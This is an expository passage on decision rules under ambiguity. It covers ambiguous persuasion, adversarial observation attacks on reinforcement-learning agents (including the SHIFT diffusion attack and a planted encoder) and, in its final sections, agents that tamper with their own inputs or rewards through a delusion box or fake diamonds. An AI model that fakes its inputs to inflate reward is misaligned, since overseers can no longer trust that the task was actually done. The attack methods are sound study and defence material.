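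One way to remove the conflict is to enlarge the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent stays consistent if its set is rectangular with respect to a fixed schedule of what it will learn. A rectangular set contains every combination of admissible probabilities for the observations with admissible beliefs after each one. In example B, "certainly a hole" is admissible after both "shadow" and "hole", so the enlarged set must include a distribution under which every patch is a hole. Cross then has a lowest value of 0 even before the reading, and the robot detours from the start.

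This robot never reverses its plan, but it no longer uses the fact that half the patches are shadows, and its guarantee has dropped from 5 to 4. In the urn, the same repair replaces the known one-third share of black balls with a range from 0.26 to 0.43. The set also has to match the schedule of observations, so a robot that gets a new sensor may need a new set. Bastianello and colleagues describe the enlargement as adding experts to a panel. They mention that keeping a single expert would also restore consistency, but they see no objective way to pick the best one.

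A robot can instead store its initial plan and follow it. In example B, it then crosses after either reading and averages 5. But the robot has to act against its current ranking, and its plan has to cover every observation it might make. If it meets evidence it did not foresee, it has to plan again and may reverse an earlier choice.

Hanany and Klibanoff update the agent's beliefs so that it still wants to follow its initial plan. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule only to distributions that keep that plan optimal. The subject may keep probabilities of black from 1/2 to 4/7 in the first version of the urn, and from 4/9 to 1/2 in the second. In example B, a robot that planned to cross keeps only probabilities for "faithful" of at least 0.4 after it reads "shadow" and at most 0.6 after it reads "hole", so it crosses in both cases.

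The drawback is that the agent's beliefs depend on its plan and on the options it had. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding a third option to the urn, a payment of 19/36 for any ball that isn't yellow. The subject's initial choices stay the same, but to stick to them, the subject must now assign black a probability between 19/36 and 4/7 in the first version and between 4/9 and 17/36 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, even though the subject has learned the same thing in both versions.

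Elga objects to narrowing a range of probabilities after turning down a bet. The same objection applies here, because planning to cross is no evidence about how someone wired the sensor. An engineer can answer that the narrowed set is only a way to carry out a plan. In that case, narrowing the set has little advantage over storing the plan.

Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give what they describe as easy-to-implement algorithms for applying the method to maxmin agents. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the method to other ambiguity-averse rules and to rules based on regret.

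The unanimity rule is dynamically consistent in a formal sense if the agent updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, a result that Bastianello and colleagues take from earlier work. Even so, the robot in example B can end up with a plan it had ruled out. At the start, always crossing beats always detouring under every distribution. After either reading, Cross and Detour are unranked, so a robot that picks arbitrarily may detour in both cases. A robot with inertia keeps crossing, because Detour never ranks above Cross.

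### When someone else designs the signal

Economists use the term *persuasion* for problems in which a sender controls what a receiver observes and wants the receiver to act in a certain way. The sender commits in advance to an *experiment*, which gives the probability of each message in each state. An experiment is therefore an observation function that the sender chooses to influence the receiver. Much of this literature builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, a model from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which both sides average.

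Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, give the example of a drug maker that wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheaper generic. We can give the two drugs the payoffs of Detour and Cross in example B. The brand-name drug always works and is worth 4 to the physician after its cost. The generic is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If it has a 0.3 probability of being ineffective, its expected value is 7, so a physician with no further evidence prescribes it.

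The drug maker can commission a study that reports "ineffective" whenever the generic is ineffective, and also two-sevenths of the time when it works. The study reports "ineffective" half the time, and this result raises the probability that the generic is ineffective to 0.6. Both drugs are then worth 4, and economists usually assume that the receiver breaks a tie in the sender's favour. The physician therefore prescribes the drug maker's product half the time, which is the most that any ordinary study can achieve. The physician's average payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, the same as without the study.

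Now suppose the physician uses maxmin and the drug maker can leave open which of a set of experiments will produce the messages. Beauchêne and colleagues call such a set an *ambiguous device*. In their model, the physician updates separately on each experiment in the set, then chooses the best action for the message received. They show that the drug maker can then persuade the physician every time.

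A sender can do this with the trick from example B. The study prints one letter, A or B, if the generic works and the other if it doesn't, but the physician doesn't know which letter means "ineffective". Whichever letter appears, the probability that the generic is ineffective could be anything from 0 to 1. The generic's lowest value is therefore 0, so the physician prescribes the brand-name drug, which is worth 4. Without the study, the physician would have prescribed the generic, with a value of 7.

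In the model of Beauchêne and colleagues, the sender also uses maxmin, so its own vagueness could hurt it. The sender can avoid this with *synonyms*, different messages that leave the receiver with the same range of beliefs and so lead to the same action. The sender can get the same expected payoff under every experiment in the set by dividing its messages among synonyms in the right way. Vagueness can help the sender even in a standard model where it would reveal everything to a Bayesian receiver. The best simple ambiguous scheme in that model divides the possible states into equal intervals and is as vague as possible within each one.

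These results depend on how the receiver updates. A physician who uses maximum likelihood treats the letter as evidence about the code. The generic works 70% of the time, so whichever letter appears is more likely to be the one for "effective", and this physician always prescribes the generic. The ambiguous study then does worse for the drug maker than the ordinary one. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, finds that a scheme built by Beauchêne and colleagues does worse than Bayesian persuasion if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood.

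Another ambiguous scheme in the same paper still beats Bayesian persuasion. Each of its messages has the same overall probability under every experiment in the set, so seeing a message gives the receiver no evidence about which experiment is in use. The sensor in example B has this property because half the patches are holes.

Dynamic consistency is a better defence. In advance, the physician values "always prescribe the generic" at 7 and "always prescribe the brand-name drug" at 4, and an ambiguous study changes neither number. A physician who sticks to the best initial plan therefore won't end up always prescribing the brand-name drug. Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves more generally that if both sides use maxmin and the receiver is dynamically consistent, the sender gains nothing from ambiguity.

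The proof uses the minimax theorem to show that the receiver's best plan against the whole set is also a best response to one particular experiment in it. If the sender had announced only that experiment, the receiver would still have been willing to follow the same plan. The sender's payoff would then have been at least its lowest payoff over the set, which is the only payoff a maxmin sender considers.

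*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) shows that a receiver with rectangular beliefs is dynamically consistent in the equilibrium that Beauchêne and colleagues describe. In the drug example, rectangularity makes the physician consistent but no harder to exploit. The enlarged set of beliefs contains a distribution under which the generic never works, so the physician prefers the brand-name drug from the start and still prescribes it every time.

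### An ambiguous signal that helps both sides

Cheng's result depends on the sender using maxmin. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) shows that a less cautious sender can gain from ambiguity even if the receiver is dynamically consistent. In the paper's introductory example, the sender is a banking regulator and the receiver is an investor. The banks are equally likely to be in good or bad health. In each cell, the first number is the regulator's payoff and the second is the investor's.

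| Investor's action | Banks in bad health | Banks in good health |
|---|---|---|
| Investment 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Investment 2 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Speculation | −4, 2 | −4, −4 |

The two sides disagree only about speculation. The investor speculates if the probability of good health is below 1/5, chooses investment 1 if it is between 1/5 and 1/2, and chooses investment 2 if it is above 1/2.

The regulator designs a stress test that recommends one of the two investments. If the recommendation fully revealed the banks' health, the investor would speculate when it was bad. The best ordinary test recommends investment 1 whenever the banks' health is bad, and a quarter of the time when it is good. After a recommendation of investment 1, the probability of good health is exactly 1/5, so the investor is still willing to follow the advice. Both sides then get 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 2 = 1.25.

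This ordinary test is a mixture of two others: with probability 3/4 it is fully informative, and with probability 1/4 it recommends investment 1 regardless of the banks' health. If the investor follows the advice, the informative test is worth 1.5 to each side and the uninformative one 0.5, so both sides would gain if the regulator used the informative test more often and the investor kept following the advice. But if the probability of the informative test rises to 0.78, the probability of good health after "investment 1" falls to 0.18, and an investor who averages over the two tests will speculate instead.

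The regulator can get around this by making the choice of test ambiguous, for example by letting a third party with some discretion choose it. Both sides still give the informative test a weight of 0.78, but the investor treats that number as ambiguous. In the worked example, the investor uses the smooth rule with φ(x) = ln(x + 5), and the regulator averages.

| Investor's plan | Value if the test is informative | Value if it is uninformative | Average | Smooth value |
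|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Speculate after "investment 1" | 2 | −1 | 1.34 | 1.19 |

Speculating after "investment 1" is a bet that the test is informative. An averaging investor would take that bet, but this investor prefers the plan whose value varies less. The regulator gets 1.28 instead of 1.25, and the investor's value, by the investor's own measure, rises from 1.25 to 1.27.

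The investor acts like an averager who has shifted some weight towards the worse test. Cheng and colleagues calculate these *effective weights* by multiplying each test's weight by the slope of φ at the investor's payoff from that test. Here the slope is 1/(x + 5), which gives 0.78 / 6.5 = 0.12 for the informative test and 0.22 / 5.5 = 0.04 for the other. Scaled to sum to 1, the effective weights are 3/4 and 1/4, the same as the mixture in the best ordinary test. If the regulator put more weight on the informative test, the investor would speculate. An investor who applies Bayes' rule with the effective weights after each message will carry out the initial plan.

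The regulator gains because both sides prefer the same test. If the investor had preferred the uninformative one, ambiguity aversion would have shifted the effective weights towards the informative test and made speculation more attractive. Cheng and colleagues prove that a sender can gain from ambiguity against a consistent receiver only by using at least one pair of experiments that both sides rank in the same order. The sender can gain even if it is more ambiguity-averse than the receiver, as the regulator is in one variant of the example.

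### Which receivers are vulnerable

How much a sender can achieve depends on the receiver's rule and on whether the receiver keeps to its initial plan. In the table, "worse off" means worse off by the receiver's own measure at the start.

| Receiver | Can an ordinary signal persuade it? | Can ambiguity give the sender more? | Can it end up worse off than with no signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Yes | No | No |
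| Ambiguity-averse, chooses afresh after each message | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Ambiguity-averse, dynamically consistent | Yes | Sometimes, if it has three or more actions | No |

A sender gains nothing from ambiguity when the receiver averages, because the receiver replaces the set of experiments with their weighted average. That average is an ordinary experiment, so the sender could have used it openly. Judged by its own probabilities, the receiver is also never worse off in expectation, since it can ignore the message. But those probabilities can be wrong, and a robot that gives "faithful" a probability of 0.9 will follow its sensor into holes if someone has inverted the sensor.

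A receiver that makes a new choice after each message tends to choose its safest action, which helps a sender that wants that action. Cheng and colleagues prove this for a class of games in which the sender wants the receiver to do anything except a default action. If one of the other actions has the same payoff in every state, a sender can use ambiguity to push a sufficiently averse receiver towards it. If the safe action is the default, ambiguity doesn't help the sender. An engineer who gives a cautious robot a safe fallback should therefore ask who would benefit if the robot always used it. If a delivery robot's fallback is a detour, for example, someone who wants to delay deliveries would benefit.

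A sender can't gain from ambiguity when a consistent receiver has only two actions, though an ordinary signal can still persuade that receiver. To gain from ambiguity, the sender needs a receiver that benefits from better information without making the best use of it. The investor does this by following the advice when speculating would earn more on average. A receiver with two actions can't. If it doesn't respond in the best way to a pair of messages, it either takes the same action after both, which wastes the information, or takes the wrong action after each, which does more harm as the information improves. A robot that can only cross or detour therefore has this protection if it keeps to its plan. The physician also has only two actions, but is harmed by choosing afresh instead of keeping to a plan.

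Maxmin is the extreme case among consistent receivers. If the investor uses maxmin and the regulator averages, the regulator can make the informative test almost certain, as long as the uninformative one remains possible. The investor's guarantee depends only on the uninformative test, under which following the advice is as good as any other choice. The regulator's payoff approaches 1.5, while the investor's guaranteed value stays at 0.5, the same as with no information.

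The investor does better in practice than this guarantee suggests, because the regulator almost always uses the informative test, which is worth 1.5 to the investor as well. In general, the sender can get arbitrarily close to its best feasible payoff, provided the receiver gets at least what it would have had with no information. Cheng and colleagues consider this much power unrealistic, so they study receivers with more moderate aversion. They prove that the sender's gain against such receivers usually remains when there are small misunderstandings about the experiment or the receiver's degree of aversion.

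These gains for the sender assume that it doesn't know how the ambiguity will resolve. Suppose the regulator privately knew which test the third party would run, and the investor knew that the regulator had this information. A regulator who expected the uninformative test would get only 0.5 from the ambiguous scheme, so it would switch to the ordinary test, which gives 1.25. The investor would then infer from an offer of the ambiguous scheme that the informative test was coming, and would speculate after "investment 1". Cheng and colleagues prove that a sender with such knowledge gains nothing from ambiguity in equilibrium. Their proof requires a receiver that draws conclusions from what the sender chooses to offer. A robot that treats its sensor's wiring as a fact of nature would not draw such conclusions, even if the installer knew the wiring.

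## Attackers who alter the agent's observations or its set of encoders

The senders in the persuasion models commit in advance to how they will produce their messages, but someone who has broken into a robot's camera feed can choose each picture after seeing what is on the road. An attacker with access to the robot's software can also corrupt one of its candidate encoders or add a new one.

### The same world, a different picture

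*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models attacks on the agent's observations as a *state-adversarial MDP*. At each step, the attacker sees the true state *s* and shows the agent another state s̃ within a known distance ε of *s*. The agent chooses its action based on s̃, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state, which the attacker can't change.

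Each permitted way of shifting the observation is a different observation function, so the agent has a candidate set with a switching encoder. The agent sees s̃ and knows only that the true state *s* lies within ε of it. It can't assign probabilities to the possible true states unless it guesses how the attacker behaves.

An ordinary MDP has a plan that is best from every starting state, but under attack there may be no such plan. Suppose the attacker can make a shadow look like a hole and vice versa. The robot crosses with probability *p* after a picture of a shadow and *r* after a picture of a hole, and otherwise detours. Over a real shadow, the attacker shows whichever picture makes crossing less likely, so with the utilities from example A the robot averages 5 + 5 × min(*p*, *r*). Over a real hole, the attacker does the opposite, and the robot averages 5 − 5 × max(*p*, *r*). No plan is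 best in both cases, because the robot can average 10 over a shadow only if it always crosses, and 5 over a hole only if it never does.

The 2020 paper proves that there may be no best plan among those that depend only on the current picture. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also relies on this result. The 2020 paper suggests future work on plans that use the agent's history.

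### Tracking the states that remain possible

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) uses the history to shrink the set of possible states, then applies maxmin to the states that remain. Suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered cells has a position sensor that an attacker can shift by one cell. A reading of 4 means that the robot is in cell 3, 4 or 5. It moves one cell east, so it must now be in cell 4, 5 or 6. If the sensor reads 4 again, only cells 4 and 5 fit both the move and the reading. After another move east, the robot is in cell 5 or 6, and a reading of 7 leaves only cell 6, so the robot's position is certain even though two of the three readings were wrong.

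As long as the attacker stays within the range and the robot knows how its moves work, this procedure never discards the true state. If M is the set of states still possible, the robot takes the action with the highest

min Q(m, a)

where the minimum runs over the states *m* in M. Q(m, a) is a learned estimate of the total reward from taking action *a* in state *m* and following the agent's plan afterwards. Sun and Zheng also use maxmin while the agent learns Q. They assume that it trains in an environment where it can see the true states and simulate an attacker.

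In one test, an agent searched a continuous map for gold while an attacker shifted its observed position. The full method averaged 176 over ten episodes. An agent that applied maxmin to every state within range of the latest observation, without using any history, averaged −71. An agent that estimated a single state from its history, without using maxmin, averaged 46.

Sun and Zheng also bound the loss from caution. The true state and the worst state the agent imagines are each within ε of the observation, so they can be up to 2ε apart. If rewards and transitions change smoothly with the state, the loss compared with a world without attacks is at most a multiple of ε. But the bound contains the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 190 for a discount factor of 0.9, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is very small.

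### Which part of the method protects the agent

Because this method uses maxmin both to learn and to act, its results don't show which use provides the protection. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) separated the two uses. Its main test was a 5 × 5 grid with gold worth 10 points in one cell and a bomb worth −10 in another. Every other move lost the agent 1 point, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 moves. The attacker could report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it.

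The researchers trained 500 sets of agents from different random seeds and tested them against 21 learned attackers. In the table, "ordinary" agents take the action with the highest Q for the cell they see. The "mixed" values come from agents that faced attackers and acted by maxmin during training but learned Q with the ordinary formula. The last column averages each agent's lowest return across the 21 attackers and the case with no attacker.

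| Learned values | Rule for acting | No attacker | Attackers trained against this combination | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 7.35 | −612 | −969 |
| Maxmin | Maxmin | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Maxmin | Ordinary | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Mixed | Ordinary | 7.45 | −564 | −950 |
| Mixed | Maxmin | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from choosing actions by maxmin. Switching to that rule improved the worst case for 90% of the agents that had learned by maxmin and 76% of those with mixed values. Learning by maxmin added a smaller gain, and training with attackers present hardly helped agents that then acted in the ordinary way.

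An attacker can exploit the agent's set of possible states, a question Sun and Zheng had left open. The full maxmin agent averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell, but −435 against attackers that could also see the agent's set. A test that hides the defence from the attacker can therefore make the defence look much better than it is.

The full maxmin agent also did very badly when nobody attacked it. For 268 of the 500 seeds, its worst result came with no attacker. About 70% of its episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-move limit. The set of possible cells still averaged 3.6 cells, and on such a small grid one of them was often next to the bomb. The learned values did not cause the poor results, since the same agent had a median score of 7.09 when it acted on them in the ordinary way.

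A robot could do far better on this grid by ignoring its observations. With rows and columns numbered from 0 to 4, the gold is in row 0 and the bomb in row 4, both in column 3. The robot can move four times towards row 0, three times towards column 4 and then once back. The walls stop it at the edges, so it reaches the gold within eight moves from any starting cell and scores at least 3, whatever the attacker shows it. Maxmin over complete plans would choose this route or a better one. The tested agent applies maxmin to one move at a time, so it has no direct reason to make moves that would reveal its position. Its poor scores are therefore stronger evidence against applying maxmin this way than against maxmin itself.

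The results were milder on a continuous version of the grid and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 points.

| Task | Condition | Ordinary Q-learning | Full maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous grid | No attacker | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Continuous grid | Trained attacker | −18.1 | 1.3 |
| CartPole | No attacker | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole | Random noise | 291 | 484 |
| CartPole | Most harmful of 32 random shifts | 300 | 459 |

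On the continuous grid, an agent that used maxmin without its history averaged −28 against a trained attacker, worse than ordinary Q-learning. These tests used only ten seeds for the grid and five for CartPole, and the trained attackers couldn't see the agent's set. In a smaller CartPole test, doubling the attacker's range lowered the maxmin agent's worst average from 500 to 140. Maxmin took about 34 times as long per decision on CartPole. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using it only when the set of possible states is large or the best actions have similar values.

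### Weighting states by what an attacker would do

An agent can also average over the possible true states. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) criticize worst-case methods for giving up too much performance when there is no attack. They define *adversarial counterfactual error* as a plan's value without an attacker minus its value with one. Their agent learns to earn a high reward while keeping an approximation of this error small.

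To estimate the error, the agent needs a probability for each state near the picture. In one version, it assumes each state in turn is the true one and measures how much the picture would change its choice of action. It divides this by the change that the most disruptive picture available from that state would cause. A ratio near 1 means an attacker would have good reason to choose this picture. The agent raises *e* to the power of each ratio and scales the results to sum to one. Two states with ratios of 1 and 0.1 get probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29.

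In a highway driving simulation, the averaging agent scored 23.8 without an attack and 22.6 under one, while a method that maximizes the worst-case value scored 24.4 and 12.4. In the video game Pong, the averaging agent got the maximum score of 21 both with and without an attack, while the worst-case method scored 13 without one and 6 under one. The worst-case method considers everything within range of the latest picture and keeps no history, so these results don't show how averaging compares with the belief-tracking version of maxmin.

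The averaging agent relies on a guess about the attacker's motives. An attacker that knows how the agent assigns its weights could choose, instead of the most disruptive observation, one that leads the agent to give the true state a low probability. The agent did lose more to an attacker trained to plan ahead. On a simulated hopping robot, its score fell from 3,766 to 2,580, but an ordinary agent's fell much further, from 4,128 to 167.

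### Pictures outside the assumed range

All of these defences assume a limit on how far the attacker can move the observation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits made earlier defences look stronger than they were. Small changes to each pixel rarely alter what an image shows. A pedestrian is still recognisable in a noisy picture, and a good denoiser can recover the original.

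The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic picture with a different meaning. One version removes the pedestrian from a driver's view. Another generates a consistent series of pictures in which the car has already passed the crossing.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | Pessimistic agent, pedestrian-removal version | Pessimistic agent, invented-series version |
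|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 |

The pessimistic agent here is the image-based version of Sun and Zheng's method, which cleans each image with a diffusion model and then applies maxmin. In their tests, it kept a score above 19 in Pong under pixel noise. SHIFT defeats it because the true state is no longer among the states the agent considers, and maxmin provides no guarantee in that case.

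Widening the range to include every realistic picture would restore the guarantee, but the agent would then learn almost nothing from its camera. An independent check is more promising. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could detect the invented series if it saw even one true picture in time. The version of the attack that removes objects stays closer to the real scene, but an object that suddenly disappears can conflict with what the agent saw earlier.

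### Certified bounds

A *certificate* is a proven lower bound on a plan's value under every attack of a given size. An agent can rank plans by their certificates, which approximates maxmin. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) computes such bounds for plans that add random noise to each observation before using it.

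The noise helps because it blurs the attacker's change. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts an observation by ε, the probability of any event changes by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.10, so a plan that scores between 0 and 100 can lose at most 10 points on average.

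The limit ε applies to a whole episode, and the derivation assumes the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. The attackers described earlier can use their full range at every step. If we combine 500 shifts of 0.05 by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the total is about 1.1. The formula then gives 0.99, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

Li and colleagues also found that moderate caution in training raises the certified bound, while too much caution lowers it. In a maintenance problem, a cautious agent repairs a machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. An extremely cautious agent repairs the machine so often that the cost outweighs this benefit.

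### A planted encoder

The attacks so far do not change the robot's software. Suppose that in example A an attacker adds a third encoder that encodes the dark patch as a shallow rut and the detour as icy.

| Plan | Encoder 1 (shadow) | Encoder 2 (hole) | Encoder 3 (planted) | Lowest value before | Lowest value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Plank | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
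| Detour | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maxmin switches from Detour to Wait, as it did with the earlier encoder that detected ice. The planted encoder only has to give low values to the plans that compete with the one the attacker wants. As with ambiguous signals, the attacker benefits from the robot's preference for plans that look safe.

The attack works because encoder 3 outputs states that the honest encoders do not. If it could output only "hole", "shadow" or probabilities for the two, each plan's value under it would lie between the values in the first two columns. No plan's minimum value would fall, so the robot would still take the detour. Restricting encoders to a fixed list of states therefore limits what an attacker can do by planting one.

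Giving encoder 3 a probability of 0.01 hardly affects an averaging robot. Suppose the robot splits the other 0.99 between encoders 1 and 2 in the ratio 7 to 3, as before. The average for Cross rises from 7 to 7.01, Plank falls from 5.1 to 5.08, Detour falls from 5 to 4.96, and Wait stays at 4.

In general, let *g* be the gap between two plans' averages before the attack and D the width of the utility scale. A planted encoder with probability *w* can reverse the plans' order only if

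w × D > (1 − w) × g

or, equivalently, w > g / (g + D). The smallest gap between Cross and another plan is 1.9, and the scale runs from 0 to 10, so the attacker needs a probability of about 0.16. If the scale had no lower limit, any probability above zero would be enough, because the encoder could assign Cross an enormous loss.

A planted encoder may start with a low probability that later rises. If its model gives each observation twice the probability that the other encoders' models do, its own probability rises from 0.01 to 0.24 after five observations. An attacker could arrange this with an encoder that predicts road texture well but mislabels holes. If the robot instead gives every encoder on its list the same weight, the attacker can simply plant several copies to increase their combined weight.

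Under maximality, adding an encoder can only permit more plans, because it enlarges the credal set. When the probability of "shadow" lay between 0.3 and 0.8, the rule excluded only Wait. If the robot also allows encoder 3 any probability, all four plans are permitted. If it caps that probability below 0.25, Detour still beats Wait under every probability in the set. Permitting Wait can change what the robot does, depending on how it chooses among permitted plans. A robot with inertia whose current plan is Wait would have switched to Detour before the attack, but now it keeps Wait.

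An attacker who can rewrite an honest encoder has more power than one who can only add encoders to the list. If encoder 2 becomes a copy of encoder 1, the lowest value for Cross becomes 10, so even a maxmin robot chooses Cross and drives into the hole.

### Minimum, mean and median

A robot could instead rank plans by their median value across encoders. Suppose a plan's values under five encoders are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and an attacker then changes some of these values to −100, starting with the highest.

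| Corrupted encoders | Minimum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 1 | −100 | −16 | 5 |
| 2 | −100 | −37.2 | 4 |
| 3 | −100 | −58.2 | −100 |

One corrupted encoder can lower a plan's minimum score as far as the scale allows. With *n* equally weighted encoders, it can move the plan's mean score by at most D/*n*, where D is the width of the scale. If the scale is unbounded, this shift has no limit.

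If at most *k* of 2*k* + 1 encoders are corrupt, the median of their values lies between two uncorrupted values, however extreme the corrupt ones are. This is because at least *k* + 1 values are no higher than the median and at least *k* + 1 are no lower, so each group includes a value from an uncorrupted encoder. With *k* + 1 corrupt encoders, the attacker can set the median to anything.

This protection is useful only if the honest encoders roughly agree. In example A with the planted encoder, the medians are 8 for Cross, 3 for Plank, 5 for Detour and 4 for Wait, so the robot crosses. The planted encoder determines this choice, because its value of 8 for Cross falls between the honest values of 10 and 0 and becomes the median. Any number between the honest values satisfies the guarantee.

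The median can also exclude a correct warning from a minority of encoders. If four encoders report a shadow and one reports a hole, the median for Cross is 10, and the robot crosses even if the lone encoder is right. Maxmin takes the lone warning into account, which is why a single planted encoder can manipulate it. No rule that uses only the encoders' outputs can act on every lone warning and also exclude every planted one.

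### How many sensors must be honest

Control engineers face the same limit when an attacker takes over some of a system's sensors, a problem they call *secure state estimation*. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) study a system with known linear dynamics and *p* noiseless sensors. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to *q* sensors and can make them report anything.

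A system with *q* of its *p* sensors under attack can provably recover its state if and only if any two different starting states would produce different honest readings on more than 2*q* sensors at some point. Suppose two states produce different readings on only 2*q* sensors. The attacker can make half of those sensors report what they would under the other state. The readings then fit the first state with one half corrupted and the second state with the other half corrupted, so the data cannot distinguish the two states. Since there are only *p* sensors, *q* must be less than *p*/2. Almost all such systems reach this limit, so a system with five sensors can usually tolerate attacks on two of them, while a system with four can tolerate an attack on only one. After a certain number of readings, collecting more does not help.

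Their best estimator looks for the state that explains the readings with the fewest attacked sensors. If three depth sensors report 12, 12 and 3 centimetres, a depth of 12 requires one attacked sensor and a depth of 3 requires two, so the estimate is 12. This search is slow when there are many sensors. A faster method picks the state with the smallest total discrepancy from the readings. When every sensor measures the same single quantity once, that state is the median.

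*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the conditions to attackers who also interfere with the system's inputs. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) runs many estimators on different subsets of the sensors and selects among their results. With five sensors and at most two attacked, at least one of the ten groups of three contains no attacked sensors.

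For a robot with several encoders, the number of corrupt encoders the condition allows depends on how many encoders can tell the relevant states apart. If only three of its five encoders ever respond differently to holes and shadows, the condition allows for one corrupt encoder, not two.

The theorem also assumes that a sensor is wrong only if someone has attacked it. But encoders that nobody has attacked can still share a mistake. Suppose five encoders were trained on the same overcast photographs and a sixth was trained to handle a low sun. When the sun is low, the first five may all mistake a shadow for a hole. An estimator that assumes as few attacked sensors as possible would then reject the only correct encoder.

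## Agents that can alter their own inputs

A robot with an arm can falsify its own input, without any outside attacker, by sticking a photograph of smooth road over its camera. Whether it gains anything by this depends on what its utility function scores and on how it learns which encoder is correct.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model an agent's ability to alter its own inputs as a *delusion box*, a mechanism between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function *d*, then observes *d(o)* instead of the true observation *o*.

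Consider an agent that maximizes a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of its observation. It gives the existence of the box a probability *p*. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least *p* per step. If it leaves the box alone, it expects some average reward r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, for a total of at most p r̄ + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once

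p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that can earn 0.5 from honest work will use the box when *p* passes 0.67, and one that can earn 0.9 will use it when *p* passes 0.91. The threshold is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so an agent that explores enough to become sure of the box will use it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can show itself observations that meet the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its next observation can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because an agent learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. If the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, the reward maximizer acts like an agent whose only goal is survival, since the box supplies full reward as long as the program stays intact.

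### Scoring states instead of observations

An agent with a utility function over states has no reason to fake its observations to raise its utility, because a false picture of a delivered parcel doesn't deliver the parcel. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves this for a small example. Three binary variables follow a fixed pattern, which breaks with a probability of 1% at each step. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. Its expected score is the probability it gives to the more likely value of the hidden variable, so it needs a good estimate. The agent could overwrite its two readings, but it leaves them alone because its model predicts that it would otherwise gradually lose track of the pattern.

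The argument that an agent scoring states will protect its sensors assumes that the world keeps surprising the agent. If the world followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern could predict everything and would have no reason to protect its sensors. The argument also assumes that the agent's model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Scoring states removes a motive for tampering, but an agent with a wrong encoder can do just as much harm without tampering.

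### Rocks, diamonds and a taped lens

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose reward comes from a separate program that also relies on observations of the world. *Input tampering* occurs when the agent changes how those observations depend on the state, beyond the range its designers intended. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes a picture to its lens, but not if it turns its head.

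In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in a goal area, as counted from its latest view of four tiles. One tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to this view, which stays there wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

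One remedy is a *history-based reward*, which depends on all the agent's past actions and observations. The reward program can then detect that the agent visited the special tile. In principle, it could reward only an agent that steps up, moves right and stops, which is the best honest plan in this grid. This shows that a suitable reward exists whenever some deterministic plan reliably does the task. But a designer who already knows the plan could program it directly, so a useful history-based reward would have to reward success however the agent achieves it.

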